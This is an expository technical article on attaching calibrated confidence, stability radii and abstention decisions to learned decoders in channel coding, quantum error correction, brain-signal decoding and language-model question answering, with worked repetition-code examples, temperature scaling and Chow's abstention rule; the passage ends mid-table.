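# Attaching confidence, stability radii and abstention flags to the outputs of learned decoders, and what they are worth when inputs drift

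## What a learned decoder returns and what a certificate can promise

A decoder recovers a message, state or label from a noisy observation of it. A radio receiver uses one to recover bits from a distorted signal, and a quantum computer uses one to work out which errors have occurred in its memory. Engineers traditionally derived decoders from a mathematical model of the noise. A learned decoder is instead a model trained on examples, each an observation paired with its correct answer. It can also return an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and sometimes it returns no answer. People and other programs use this information to decide whether to request a retransmission, call a slower decoder or put a word on a screen. How far they can rely on it, especially once the noise no longer resembles the training examples, can partly be answered exactly.

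In channel decoding, the sender adds redundant bits so that only certain strings, called codewords, are legal. The receiver then looks for the codeword that best fits the received signal. This search is NP-hard for general linear codes, according to *Score Based Error Correcting Code Decoder* (2026), so practical decoders often approximate it. Learned decoders range from networks that tune the steps of belief propagation, the classical method that passes reliability estimates between bits and checks, to transformers that depart much further from it (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, 2026).

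In quantum error correction, nobody can look at the stored state directly. Repeated check measurements give a pattern called the syndrome, and the decoder infers from it whether the errors, taken together, have changed the stored value. Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, built a convolutional network, Cascade, that takes in the syndrome and returns a probability for each stored value. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, turned recordings from a paralysed man's speech cortex into probabilities over speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, from which a language model picked words. A language model that answers multiple-choice questions is also a decoder, with the question as the observation and the right option as the label. Mariya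 (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, took the probability a model gave each option letter as its next token, rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, and used the largest as the confidence.

Such a confidence score can be highly reliable or nearly worthless. Confidence is well calibrated if, among outputs with confidence c, a fraction c are right. Gu and colleagues trained Cascade at one high noise level and found its confidence well calibrated at other levels too. Qwen2.5-7B, one of Mariya's models, gave more than 0.99 confidence to its answers on 68.9% of the English medical questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right.

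### One bit, three copies

Suppose a sender picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and transmits it three times. The channel flips each copy independently with probability p = 0.1, and the decoder takes the majority. MacKay introduces error correction with this code in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* and proves that no rule errs less often than the majority vote under these assumptions. The code doesn't need a learned decoder, but it is a useful example because every quantity a decoder might report has an exact value, which a network could at best reproduce.

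If 110 arrives, each 1 is nine times as likely to have come from a sent 1 as from a sent 0 (0.9 against 0.1), and the 0 favours a sent 0 by the same factor. The odds in favour of 1 are 9 × 9 / 9 = 9 to 1, so the confidence, the probability that a 1 was sent, is 0.90. If 111 arrives, the odds are 9³ = 729 to 1, and the confidence is 729/730, or 0.9986.

The majority is wrong when two or three copies flip. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) counts three ways for exactly two copies to flip, so at p = 0.1 the error rate is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%, compared with 10% for a bit sent once.

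The decoder could also abstain (coding theory calls this an erasure) unless all three copies agree. Czabán, Kálmán and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition-code-based readout error detection and correction across hardware platforms and generations*, apply this rule to the measurement results of quantum processors. The share of inputs that get an answer, the coverage, is (1 − p)³ + p³ = 73%. An answer is wrong only if all three copies flipped, so the error rate among answered inputs, the selective risk, is p³ / ((1 − p)³ + p³) = 0.001 / 0.730, or 0.14%. Abstaining on 27% of the inputs cuts the error rate about twentyfold.

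| What arrives | Share of inputs | Confidence in the majority | Wrong majorities, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three copies agree | 73% | 0.9986 | 0.1% |
| Two against one | 27% | 0.90 | 2.7% |
| Any input | 100% | 0.972 on average | 2.8% |

The average confidence, 0.972, is one minus the error rate. This is true of any calibrated decoder, so comparing the two is a simple first test of calibration when the true error rate has been measured.

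### The runtime record

The runtime record is the set of fields that a decoder returns with an output at the moment of use, and several working systems return parts of it. The quantum decoder in *Latency-Constrained Hardware-Aware Quantum Error Correction Co-Design with Adaptive Confidence-Gated Neural Decoding* (2026) returns a correction with a calibrated confidence, and passes the case to a second, conventional decoder when the confidence falls below a threshold. Kim, Ko and Lee (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, use an ensemble of networks to decode spoken commands from scalp recordings. They compute how spread out the ensemble's prediction is and how far the top option leads the runner-up, and let the system abstain.

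A full record has six fields. Five of them have values in the three-copy code, if the decoder answers only unanimous inputs and the comparison decoder is a crude one that reads only the last copy:

| Field | What it holds | For 110 | For 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How likely the answer is to be right | 0.90 | 0.9986 |
| Stability radius | The size of input change within which the answer provably stays the same | 0 flips | 1 flip |
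| Agreement | Whether other decoders return the same answer | No | Yes |
| Input fit | How ordinary the input is beside the data behind the certificate | Expected in 4.5% of inputs | Expected in 36.5% of inputs |
| Abstention flag | Whether to withhold the answer | Withhold | Answer |

The sixth field is scope, the conditions under which each of the other values holds, and it is probably the easiest to leave out. The confidence of 0.90 holds only if the two bits are equally likely and flips occur independently at a rate of 0.1. The radius depends only on the majority rule, so it would stay the same under any change in the channel.

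Despite that sturdiness, a radius doesn't show whether the output is correct. If the sender transmitted 000 and all three copies flipped, the decoder returns 1, and this wrong answer is as stable as a right one would have been. Blum and Saless make the same distinction in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learning* (2026), which deals with attackers who corrupt training data. They say a stability certificate guarantees only that a bounded attack would not change the prediction. Their own learners certify that the prediction is correct, assuming that the true rule is simple enough and that the attacker corrupted no more than a stated amount of data.

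### Witnesses and statistical bounds

From here on, a certificate means a stated bound on error or change, together with the assumptions and the probability under which it holds. In computer science the word has an older and stricter sense. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) studies programs that return each output with a witness, an easily checked proof that this particular output is correct. Its opening example is a program that decides whether the points of a network can each be given one of two colours so that every link joins different colours. The program returns such a colouring if one exists, and otherwise returns a closed loop with an odd number of links, which cannot be coloured this way. A user can check either witness without trusting the program or knowing how it works.

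Even a witness can depend on a precondition. Binary search proves that a number is missing from a sorted list by returning the two adjacent entries it would fall between. If the list is unsorted, those entries do not prove that the number is missing, and binary search does not check whether the list is sorted.

A decoder cannot supply a witness that its answer is the message that was sent, because different messages can produce the same observation. For example, 111 can come from 111 or, with three flips, from 000. More computing power would not help. McConnell and colleagues show that randomised algorithms with a small chance of error are also hard to check deterministically, but for a different reason. If a quick check for their answers existed, one could rerun the algorithm until an answer passed, which would eliminate the error. Rerunning a decoder on the same observation adds no information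 about which message was sent.

A decoder can supply a witness for a weaker claim, that its output is a valid codeword. Every linear code has a parity-check matrix H. As Lei and colleagues explain, the receiver multiplies the received bits by H modulo 2, and a non-zero result (the syndrome) means that an error has occurred. The three-copy code needs two checks, that the first bit equals the second and that the second equals the third. Anyone can repeat these checks on the decoder's output to prove that it is a valid codeword, but they don't show whether it is the codeword that was sent. Casting out nines, a digit-sum check on multiplication that McConnell and colleagues also discuss, has the same limitation. It accepts 156 as the product of 12 and 13, but it would also accept 165, which has the same digit sum.

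A valid codeword can still be wrong, and on real machines this happens often enough to matter. If flips are independent, each extra copy cuts the error among unanimous readings about ninefold at p = 0.1, and by more at lower flip rates. Czabán and colleagues tested this on an IBM superconducting processor, where imperfect gates make the copies. A single faulty gate can corrupt several copies in the same way, and the wrong result then passes as a valid codeword. For two of the three kinds of input they tried, going from two copies to four did not appreciably help. On a trapped-ion machine with much more accurate gates, a third copy typically did help.

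Some conventional decoders have proven worst-case guarantees. Matching decoders, for example, pair up detected errors to minimize the total distance between partners, and they correct every error below a weight set by the code. Neural decoders have no such guarantee, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, and a network could in principle fail on a particular low-weight error every time. They tested Cascade down to a failure rate of about two in 10¹¹ and found no sign of this. The result is strong empirical evidence for the noise they simulated, but applying it to other noise requires a separate argument.

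A certificate of correctness for a learned decoder will nearly always be statistical. In *Conformal Decode-or-Erase* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a radio receiver keeps a set of candidate messages, using a threshold chosen on labelled packets so that the set contains the true message with a prescribed probability. The receiver answers when a single candidate remains and otherwise requests a retransmission. It can answer wrongly only if the true message is missing from the set, so the probability of a wrong answer is no greater than the probability that the set omits the true message.

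### Three questions for any certificate

The same three questions sort out nearly every certificate: what does it bound, over which randomness, and under which assumptions?

Song and colleagues bound the undetected error rate, which is the share of all packets that the receiver answers and gets wrong. In the three-copy code with abstention this is 0.1%, close to the selective risk of 0.14%, because the decoder answers most inputs. The two rates can differ greatly when a decoder rarely answers. One that answers 1% of its inputs and gets half of those wrong has an undetected error rate of only 0.5% but a selective risk of 50%. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues for bounding the error given that the model answered, since a user can always see whether it did. That seems right for someone who has received an answer, but a network operator who counts the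 total damage across all traffic has good reason to prefer the undetected error rate.

Song and colleagues' bound is an average over random test packets, channels and calibration sets, the labelled packets on which they set the threshold. It may therefore not hold for the particular calibration set used in a device.

The bound holds however poor the network is, though a poor network abstains more often. It assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration packets and the new packet were equally likely to have come in any order. Song and colleagues suggest calibrating on pilot packets or on packets whose checksum confirmed an earlier decoding. The second option looks risky because packets that some decoder has already got right are likely to be easier than packets in general, so a threshold set on them may be too generous for the rest.

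### This input and the average input

Most statistical certificates concern an average over inputs. The standard guarantee for a set of candidates is marginal, which *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) defines as holding on average over the inputs that may arrive. Set coverage is the chance that such a set contains the truth, and it differs from the share of inputs the decoder answers.

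Mariya's results show that sets can meet a coverage target on average without being very informative. With a target of 90%, Qwen's sets on the English questions contained the right option 90.5% of the time. But about a quarter of those sets listed all four options, so they were certain to include the right one. The rest included it roughly 87% of the time. The guarantee held throughout, but only 23% of the English sets and 5% of the Arabic sets contained a single option, which a reader could take as an answer.

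Some guarantees fall between an average over all inputs and a promise for each input. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) calibrates separately within each class, so that every class reaches the target and good results on a common class cannot make up for poor results on a rare one. The guarantee is still an average over the inputs in each class.

In the three-copy code the average error is 2.8%, but the error for 110 is 10%, so a receiver that receives 110 and quotes the average understates its risk more than threefold. Even the 10% is a rate over all the transmissions in which 110 arrives, and doesn't tell us whether the bit was a 1 in this one. Only a witness or a stability radius is strictly about the single input, and neither establishes which bit was sent.

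### Three kinds of shift

Every probability so far is based on the assumption that the inputs in use resemble those used to compute the certificate. Distribution shift, or drift, is any difference between the two, sudden or gradual. We write x for the input and y for the right answer.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while the probability P(y | x) of each answer given the input stays the same. The quantum system with two decoders produces this shift by design, because its second decoder receives only the cases on which the network was unsure. Those cases are a much harder mix than the hardware generates, but the probability of each answer given a particular syndrome is unchanged.

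In **label shift**, the frequency P(y) of each answer changes, but the distribution P(x | y) of inputs for each answer stays the same. In the three-copy code, this happens when the sender starts to favour 0 and the channel doesn't change. The confidence of 0.90 for 110 is then wrong, because it was calculated for a sender equally likely to send 0 or 1. Mariya's two benchmarks differ in many ways, including how often option A is correct, which is 33.7% of the time for the English questions and about 24% for the Arabic ones.

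In **conditional shift**, the relationship between input and answer changes for some other reason, typically because the noise or the meaning of the signal has changed. The same x should then be decoded as a different y, or as the same y with different confidence.

Real drift usually changes both how often each input occurs and how strongly it supports an answer. If the flip rate p of the three-copy channel rises, split votes become more common and each is weaker evidence, since the confidence for 110 is exactly 1 − p. The neural activity that Card and colleagues recorded shifted slowly over the months of use, so they recalibrated their decoder continuously in the background.

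## Producing a confidence score and calibrating it

Most confidence scores start as logits, the unbounded numbers in a network's last layer, one for each possible answer. The softmax function turns logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to one:

π_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The decoder returns the answer with the largest π_k, and that value is the usual confidence score. It looks like a probability whatever the logits are, so its appearance is not evidence that it matches how often the answer is right. With two possible answers, a single logit z is enough. The probability of the first answer is σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the sign of z determines the answer, and |z| determines the confidence.

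With three or more answers there are other ways to reduce the probabilities to one number. The margin is the difference between the top two, and the entropy, −Σ π_k ln π_k, measures how widely the probabilities are spread. These scores can rank the same two outputs differently:

| Probabilities of the three answers | Largest | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
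| 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 1.05 |

The first output looks safer by its higher top probability and lower entropy, but the second looks safer by its larger margin. If the probabilities were exact, the top probability would be the best score, because it would be the chance that the answer is right. The other scores can help only when the probabilities are inaccurate.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure the confidence of a language model that reasons before answering. They let the model write a rationale, then take its next-token probabilities over the option letters. A second rationale for the same question can lead to different probabilities, so this confidence depends on the particular run as well as on the question.

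### Confidence from a matching decoder

Matching decoders for quantum codes don't produce logits, but we can compute a confidence score from the weights they assign to faults. A fault with probability p has weight ln((1 − p)/p), so rarer faults have higher weights, and the decoder looks for the set of faults with the lowest total weight that explains the syndrome. We then force it to find the lowest-weight explanation with the opposite effect on the stored value. The difference between the two total weights is called the complementary gap. *Error mitigation for logical circuits using decoder confidence* (Dincă, Chan and Benjamin, 2025) gives an example in which the two explanations have weights 3 and 5, so the gap is 2.

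In the three-copy code with a flip rate of 0.1, each flip adds a penalty of ln 9 = 2.20. If 110 arrives, one bit was flipped if a 1 was sent and two if a 0 was sent, so the penalties differ by 2.20. This difference is the logarithm of the 9 to 1 odds in favor of 1, and σ(2.20) gives the confidence of 0.90.

The gap is exact here because each message has only one explanation. In a larger code, many sets of faults can lead to the same outcome. Suppose one outcome has four explanations, the other has one, and all five possible explanations are equally likely. The gap is then zero, although the odds are 4 to 1. Dentelski (2026), in *Neural network decoder confidence as a learned proxy for the logical gap*, identifies this as a structural limitation of the gap, along with correlations between errors that the matching weights leave out.

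### What cross-entropy training aims at

A network that learns from examples could in principle take both into account. Its usual training loss, cross-entropy or log loss, is −ln q for each example, where q is the probability the network gave to the right answer. Take an input for which the right answer is 1 with probability η in the training data. If the network gives 1 the probability q, its average loss on that input is

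−η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q).

The derivative with respect to q is (q − η)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero only at q = η. The best logit is therefore ln(η/(1 − η)), the log-odds of the answer given the input. The complementary gap approximates the same quantity.

Reinforcement learning often rewards a language model whenever the answer it samples is right. If an answer is right with probability 0.7 and the model gives it probability q, the expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. Gao and colleagues point out that such a reward pushes the model towards certainty in the most likely answer. Consistent with this, *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) reports from earlier work that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning tend to spoil their calibration.

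Even a network that reaches the cross-entropy target has learned η only for its training distribution. Decoder training often mixes noise levels without giving the network the noise level of each example. The target is then an average of the correct values of η for each level, weighted by the probability of that level given the input.

Suppose a network learns to decode the three-copy code from an even mixture of two channels, one that flips 5% of bits and one that flips 15%. For a split vote such as 110, the correct confidence is 0.95 on the first channel and 0.85 on the second. The noisier channel supplies 73% of the split votes, so the network's training target is 0.27 × 0.95 + 0.73 × 0.85 = 0.877, which is underconfident on the first channel and overconfident on the second. For 111 the target is 0.9976. On a single channel, 0.877 would be correct at a flip rate of 12.3% and 0.9976 at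 11.8%, so even a perfectly trained network is slightly miscalibrated on a channel near 12% and more so on one further away.

### Ranking and calibration

Miscalibration of this kind may not matter if the goal is only to withhold the least reliable outputs, because thresholding depends only on the order of the scores. The AUC is a common measure of that order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUC unchanged.

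Two hypothetical decoders each get 70 out of 100 two-way choices right. Decoder A gives 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one. It ranks its answers perfectly, so withholding those below 0.515 would remove all its errors. But its confidence is badly calibrated, since the answers at 0.52 are always right and those at 0.51 are always wrong. Decoder B gives every answer 0.70, which is perfectly calibrated because 70% of its answers are right, but this score can't help decide which answers to withhold because it is the same for all of them.

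The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort outputs by confidence into 15 bins of equal width. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of outputs that are correct. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. The maximum calibration error is the largest difference.

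Log loss measures calibration and ranking together and needs no bins. Dentelski makes good use of the fact that its expected value is the sum of two parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains even when the exact probabilities are known. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the exact ones. The first part is the same for all decoders on the same inputs, so the difference in expected log loss between two decoders equals the difference in their average divergence, even if nobody can compute the exact probabilities.

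| | Decoder A | Decoder A after temperature scaling | Decoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ECE with 15 bins | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Log loss (natural logarithm) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The middle column uses the best temperature for decoder A, found by the method described below. Log loss improves, as expected, but the ECE nearly doubles. Before scaling, all of A's outputs fell into one bin, where the underconfident right answers and the overconfident wrong ones partly cancelled out. Scaling moved the outputs into separate bins, so these errors no longer cancelled. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence of good calibration by itself, and anyone who reports one should also give the bins and the log loss.

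### Temperature scaling

Calibration needs fresh data because a network can become overconfident on its training set. Guo and colleagues note that once a network classifies nearly all training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. In one of their image experiments, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss was getting worse.

Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number:

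1. Freeze the network, run it on a labelled calibration set and store the logits.
2. Divide all the logits by a positive number T, the temperature, and recompute the softmax. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the calibration set.
4. In use, divide the logits of every new input by the same T.

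For example, a two-way decoder that gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 has logits of size ln 99 = 4.60. If it is right 90% of the time, the logits should have size ln 9 = 2.20, so the temperature is T = 4.60/2.20 = 2.09.

The third step is easy. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is convex in 1/T, so a simple bisection search finds the minimum. At the minimum, the observed log loss equals the log loss expected under the scaled probabilities. The method also works when a service provides probabilities but no logits, since raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one gives the same result.

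Temperature scaling fails if the calibration set contains no errors. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the decoder's confidence approaches 100% on every output. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above, or smoothing the fit. The problem is more serious for more accurate decoders. A decoder with the three-copy code's 2.8% error rate has about a 6% chance of making no errors on 100 examples. At the lowest failure rate in Gu and colleagues' tests, Cascade would make about one error in 50 billion examples, so in practice its temperature would have to be fitted on noisier data.

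Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, but it often works very well where errors are plentiful. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier with 100 classes from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which fits a full matrix of weights to the logits, raised the ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the calibration data. On a news dataset with an ECE of only 0.85%, temperature scaling made no improvement. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

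Temperature scaling never changes which answer scores highest. With two possible answers, it can't change how inputs rank by confidence either, because the confidence σ(|z|/T) rises with |z| at any temperature. With three or more, that ranking can change. Logits of (1, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.576 and logits of (3, 2.9, 0) give 0.512, but at T = 3 the confidences become 0.411 and 0.428. Raising T shifts probability to both of the first input's lower-scoring answers, while the second input's runner-up was already almost as probable as its top answer.

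Such swaps rarely help much. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare classifiers with an ideal one that accepts inputs in order of how likely it is to be right. They find that order-preserving calibration does little to close the gap, and that scores that use richer features or several models do more. T can also be chosen to optimise the ranking directly, as Cattelan and Silva do in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023). They don't tune T for scores based on the largest logit or the margin between logits, since no temperature changes those rankings.

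Retraining can change the ranking more. Gao and colleagues trained four small language models with the Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities and the right answer. Exact probabilities also minimise this score. The comparison models learned from right-or-wrong rewards, and all models then received temperature scaling. On a difficult multiple-choice test, at a 20% error rate among accepted answers, the models trained with the Brier score answered 12.3 to 38.2 percentage points more of the questions than the comparison models. These gains relied on thresholds chosen in hindsight, so a working system would probably gain somewhat less. On tasks where the models judged whether a proposed solution was correct, the ranking could improve while overall accuracy fell.

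### A learned decoder against matching

Dentelski tested a learned confidence score by comparing it with the complementary gap on the surface code. This code stores one logical qubit in a grid of physical qubits, and its distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored value undetected. The learned decoder was a published graph neural network that takes the checks that fired, with their positions in space and time, and returns a single logit. A separate version was trained for each code distance and number of measurement rounds. The training data for every version was an even mixture of five physical error rates, from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the rate was not an input.

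Its opponents were two forms of matching. Standard matching ignores correlations between the code's two types of check, although a single fault can trigger both. Correlated matching decodes once, adjusts the costs of faults that tend to accompany the ones it found, and then compares the two logical outcomes using the adjusted costs. In each of eight settings, all decoders received the same 100 million simulated syndromes at an error rate of 0.5%. These are the results with as many rounds as the distance:

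| Distance | Decoder, ranked by its own score | Errors at full coverage | Errors per million answers at 90% coverage | AUC | Log loss (thousandths of a bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Standard matching | 1.41% | 1,533 | 0.967 | 59.3 |
| 5 | Correlated matching | 1.09% | 688 | 0.975 | 44.5 |
| 5 | Network | 0.94% | 464 | 0.979 | 38.3 |
| 7 | Standard matching | 1.00% | 514 | 0.978 | 41.6 |
| 7 | Correlated matching | 0.60% | 122 | 0.986 | 24.4 |
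| 7 | Network | 0.73% | 202 | 0.984 | 29.6 |
| 9 | Standard matching | 0.68% | 181 | 0.984 | 28.4 |
| 9 | Correlated matching | 0.31% | 23 | 0.992 | 12.7 |
| 9 | Network | 0.41% | 51 | 0.990 | 17.0 |

The network beats standard matching at every distance, but it beats correlated matching only at distance 5. At distance 9 it makes 1.35 times as many errors as correlated matching at full coverage, and 2.3 times as many when both withhold the least confident tenth of their outputs. The gap widens because the network's confidence scores are worse at identifying its errors.

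An earlier version of the paper, from August 2026, was more favourable to the network. It compared the network only with standard matching, and found that the network had a lower error rate at all three distances over the useful range of coverage and was better calibrated. The November revision keeps those measurements and adds the stronger baseline. Much of the apparent advantage of learned confidence came from the incomplete error model in standard matching.

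The revised result also depends on how one builds the correlated gap. If each logical outcome gets its own adjusted matching weights, the error rate of correlated matching at distance 7 and 90% coverage rises 2.8-fold, and the network again has the lower error rate. Dentelski argues that it is more consistent to use the same weights for both outcomes. This seems right, since otherwise the gap compares weights from two different noise models. Runtime records that include a gap should still specify which construction was used.

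Dentelski calibrated the scores by multiplying each one by a factor α, fitted to the observed failures. This is temperature scaling with α = 1/T, and an α below 1 means the score was overconfident. The fitted α was 0.83 to 0.86 for standard matching, 0.94 to 0.97 for correlated matching, and 0.92 to 1.04 for the network. At distances 7 and 9, α alone fits correlated matching well. The network often needs an added constant too, and its α varies irregularly from one trained version to the next.

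At distance 3, the code is small enough to compute the exact probability of each logical outcome for every syndrome. The network's probabilities differed from the exact ones by 2.2 thousandths of a bit on average, compared with 17.0 for correlated matching and 28.5 for standard matching. They differed by only 0.66 thousandths from the exact probabilities for the mixture of noise levels used in training, as the derivation from cross-entropy predicts. The network was also overconfident, which is expected because the test used the noisiest level in the mixture. But the mixture can't explain everything, because the calibration of both matching scores also changed with the noise level, even though their edge weights were always based on the correct one.

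It is unclear why the network falls behind at larger distances. It may approximate its target less well there, or the correlated gap may come closer to the exact probabilities, which nobody can compute to check. Among the 20 million syndromes on which the distance-9 network was most confident, it failed 27 times, while its fitted calibration curve predicts about one failure. In 15 of these cases its logit implied odds of more than 60 million to one. Correlated matching had no failures in its own most confident fifth. These are few events from a single trained network, but they show that a calibration fitted at moderate confidence may not hold at very high confidence.

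### Two decoders of brain signals

Brain signals offer far less data. The speech decoder of Kim and colleagues chooses between 12 spoken words and rest, with only about 100 recordings of each per person. They fit a separate temperature to each network in the ensemble, on roughly 8 to 12 recordings per class, and then average the networks' probabilities. The average's Brier score is never worse than the networks' mean Brier score. Gao and colleagues use an identity that shows why: the average's squared error equals the networks' mean squared error minus their mean squared distance from the average. The gain is larger when the networks disagree more, but a system must compute the average to get it.

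Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 6.8% for EEGNet, a widely used single network, to 4.1% for an ensemble of eight networks and 2.3% for an ensemble of 64. With 32 networks, accuracy was 70.9% when the system answered every input and 87.0% when it answered only the half with the lowest entropy. All of these tests were within one person's recordings, and the calibration data came from the end of the training data, so the test conditions were probably close to those of calibration.

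In *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, Kim and Parker Jones (2025) split their recordings chronologically, which is a harder test. Nine people imagined four movements, each standing for a robot command such as grasp or release. The worst calibrated of four decoders, which classifies signals by the covariance between electrodes, was right 58.7% of the time on validation data but only 30.0% on later test data, where guessing would give 25%. Its average confidence on the test data was still 0.728, and its ECE was 0.410. Calibration can be lost in this way when inputs drift, but Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that a change in the inputs alone doesn't always destroy it.

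These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.428 here. The calibration results may come from a slightly different set of trials, but the decoder was grossly overconfident either way.

To compensate, Kim and Parker Jones averaged this decoder's probabilities with a uniform distribution. That lowered its mean confidence to 0.49, still far above its accuracy, and left the ranking of predictions by largest probability unchanged. They also tested a monitor that decides from confidence alone whether to halt the robot. It made the correct choice, halting a wrong command or letting a right one through, for 71.4% of this decoder's commands. Since 70% of the commands were wrong, halting every command would have been correct almost as often.

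## Choosing which outputs to withhold

A confidence score is useful once there is a rule for acting on it. The score below which a decoder should withhold its answer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one. C. K. Chow studied this choice for character recognition in papers published in 1957 and 1970. The subject is now called selective classification.

### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing and an abstention c. If the decoder's best answer to an input is right with probability q, answering costs 1 − q on average and abstaining costs c. The decoder should therefore answer when

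q ≥ 1 − c.

For each input, the rule either releases or withholds the output, whichever has the lower expected harm, so no other rule has a lower total expected harm. The threshold depends only on c, the ratio of the harm from withholding an output to the harm from releasing a wrong one. If a wrong packet does twenty times as much harm as a retransmission, c is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a withheld answer a loss of c. In the three-copy code with a flip rate of 0.1, a split vote has confidence 0.90, so the decoder should withhold split votes when c is below 0.10. At c = 0.05, withholding them gives an expected loss of 0.27 × 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.0145 per input, about half the 0.028 from answering everything. At c = 0.2, withholding them gives an expected loss of 0.055, so the decoder should always answer. With K possible answers, the best one has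 a probability of at least 1/K, so abstaining never reduces the expected loss when c is above 1 − 1/K.

Chow's rule compares q with a fixed threshold, so q must be a calibrated probability, and ranking outputs well is not enough. The network trained on a mixture of two channels gives split votes a confidence of 0.877, so at c = 0.10 it withholds all of them. This is correct on the noisier channel, but on the cleaner one split votes are right 95% of the time, so abstaining has twice the expected loss of answering.

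### Erasures and undetected errors

In 1968 David Forney arrived at the same kind of rule for error-correcting codes. Forney's decoder returns message m for an observation y only if

P(y | m) ≥ e^(nT) × (sum of P(y | m′) over all other messages m′),

where n is the length of the code and T is a number that the designer chooses. Otherwise it declares an erasure. If all messages are equally likely beforehand, the condition requires posterior odds of at least e^(nT) to 1 in favour of m. This is Chow's rule with c = 1/(1 + e^(nT)). A negative T lets several messages pass at once, and the decoder then returns a list.

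Raising T produces more erasures and fewer undetected errors. A code that repeats each bit five times, again with a flip rate of 0.1, has three useful settings:

| Odds required | Outputs withheld | Share erased | Undetected errors, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 to 1 | None | 0% | 0.86% |
| Above 9, up to 729 to 1 | Votes of three against two | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| Above 729, up to 59,049 to 1 | All votes that are not unanimous | 41% | 0.001% |

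Chow's rule minimizes c times the share erased plus the undetected error rate, so no other rule can lower either quantity without raising the other.

For long codes nobody can list the cases like this, so theorists bound averages over randomly drawn codes instead. Merhav and Weinberger (2024), in *A Toolbox for Refined Information-Theoretic Analyses with Applications*, describe a counting method that gives the exact exponential rate at which these averages shrink with code length, including for Forney's decoder.

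Elkayam and Feder (2026), in *One-Shot Information Theory via the Pairwise Error Probability*, bound both kinds of failure at a fixed length for a related rule. They score each candidate message by the probability that a randomly drawn codeword would fit the observation better. With M messages and a margin γ, the decoder answers only if the best candidate's score is at most e^(−γ)/M and every rival's score is at least e^γ times the best score. The ordinary error rate with M messages is at most B(M), the average of min(1, M × p), where p is the score of the true message. The undetected error rate is at most e^(−γ) B(M), and the erasure rate is at most B(e^γ M).

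A margin of ln 100, or about 4.6, cuts the bound on undetected errors a hundredfold, but it raises the bound on erasures to the error bound of a code with a hundred times as many messages. Elkayam and Feder know of no matching lower bound that covers all decision rules.

Their analysis also shows that a lower undetected error rate is no evidence that a decoder withholds the right outputs. If the decoder computes the scores against the code's own list of codewords, the best candidate always ranks first out of M, however small its lead, so only the random number that breaks ties determines whether the score passes. With γ = 4.6, the decoder withholds 99% of its outputs at random, which cuts the undetected error rate a hundredfold but leaves the selective risk unchanged.

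### The risk-coverage curve

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener formalised the trade between risk and coverage for machine learning in 2010. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks, with a method for choosing a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. The risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every coverage, as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. Here is one for ten hypothetical outputs, sorted by confidence:

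| Outputs answered | Confidence of the last one | Last one right? | Selective risk | Selective risk in the ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | No | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | Yes | 25% | 0% |
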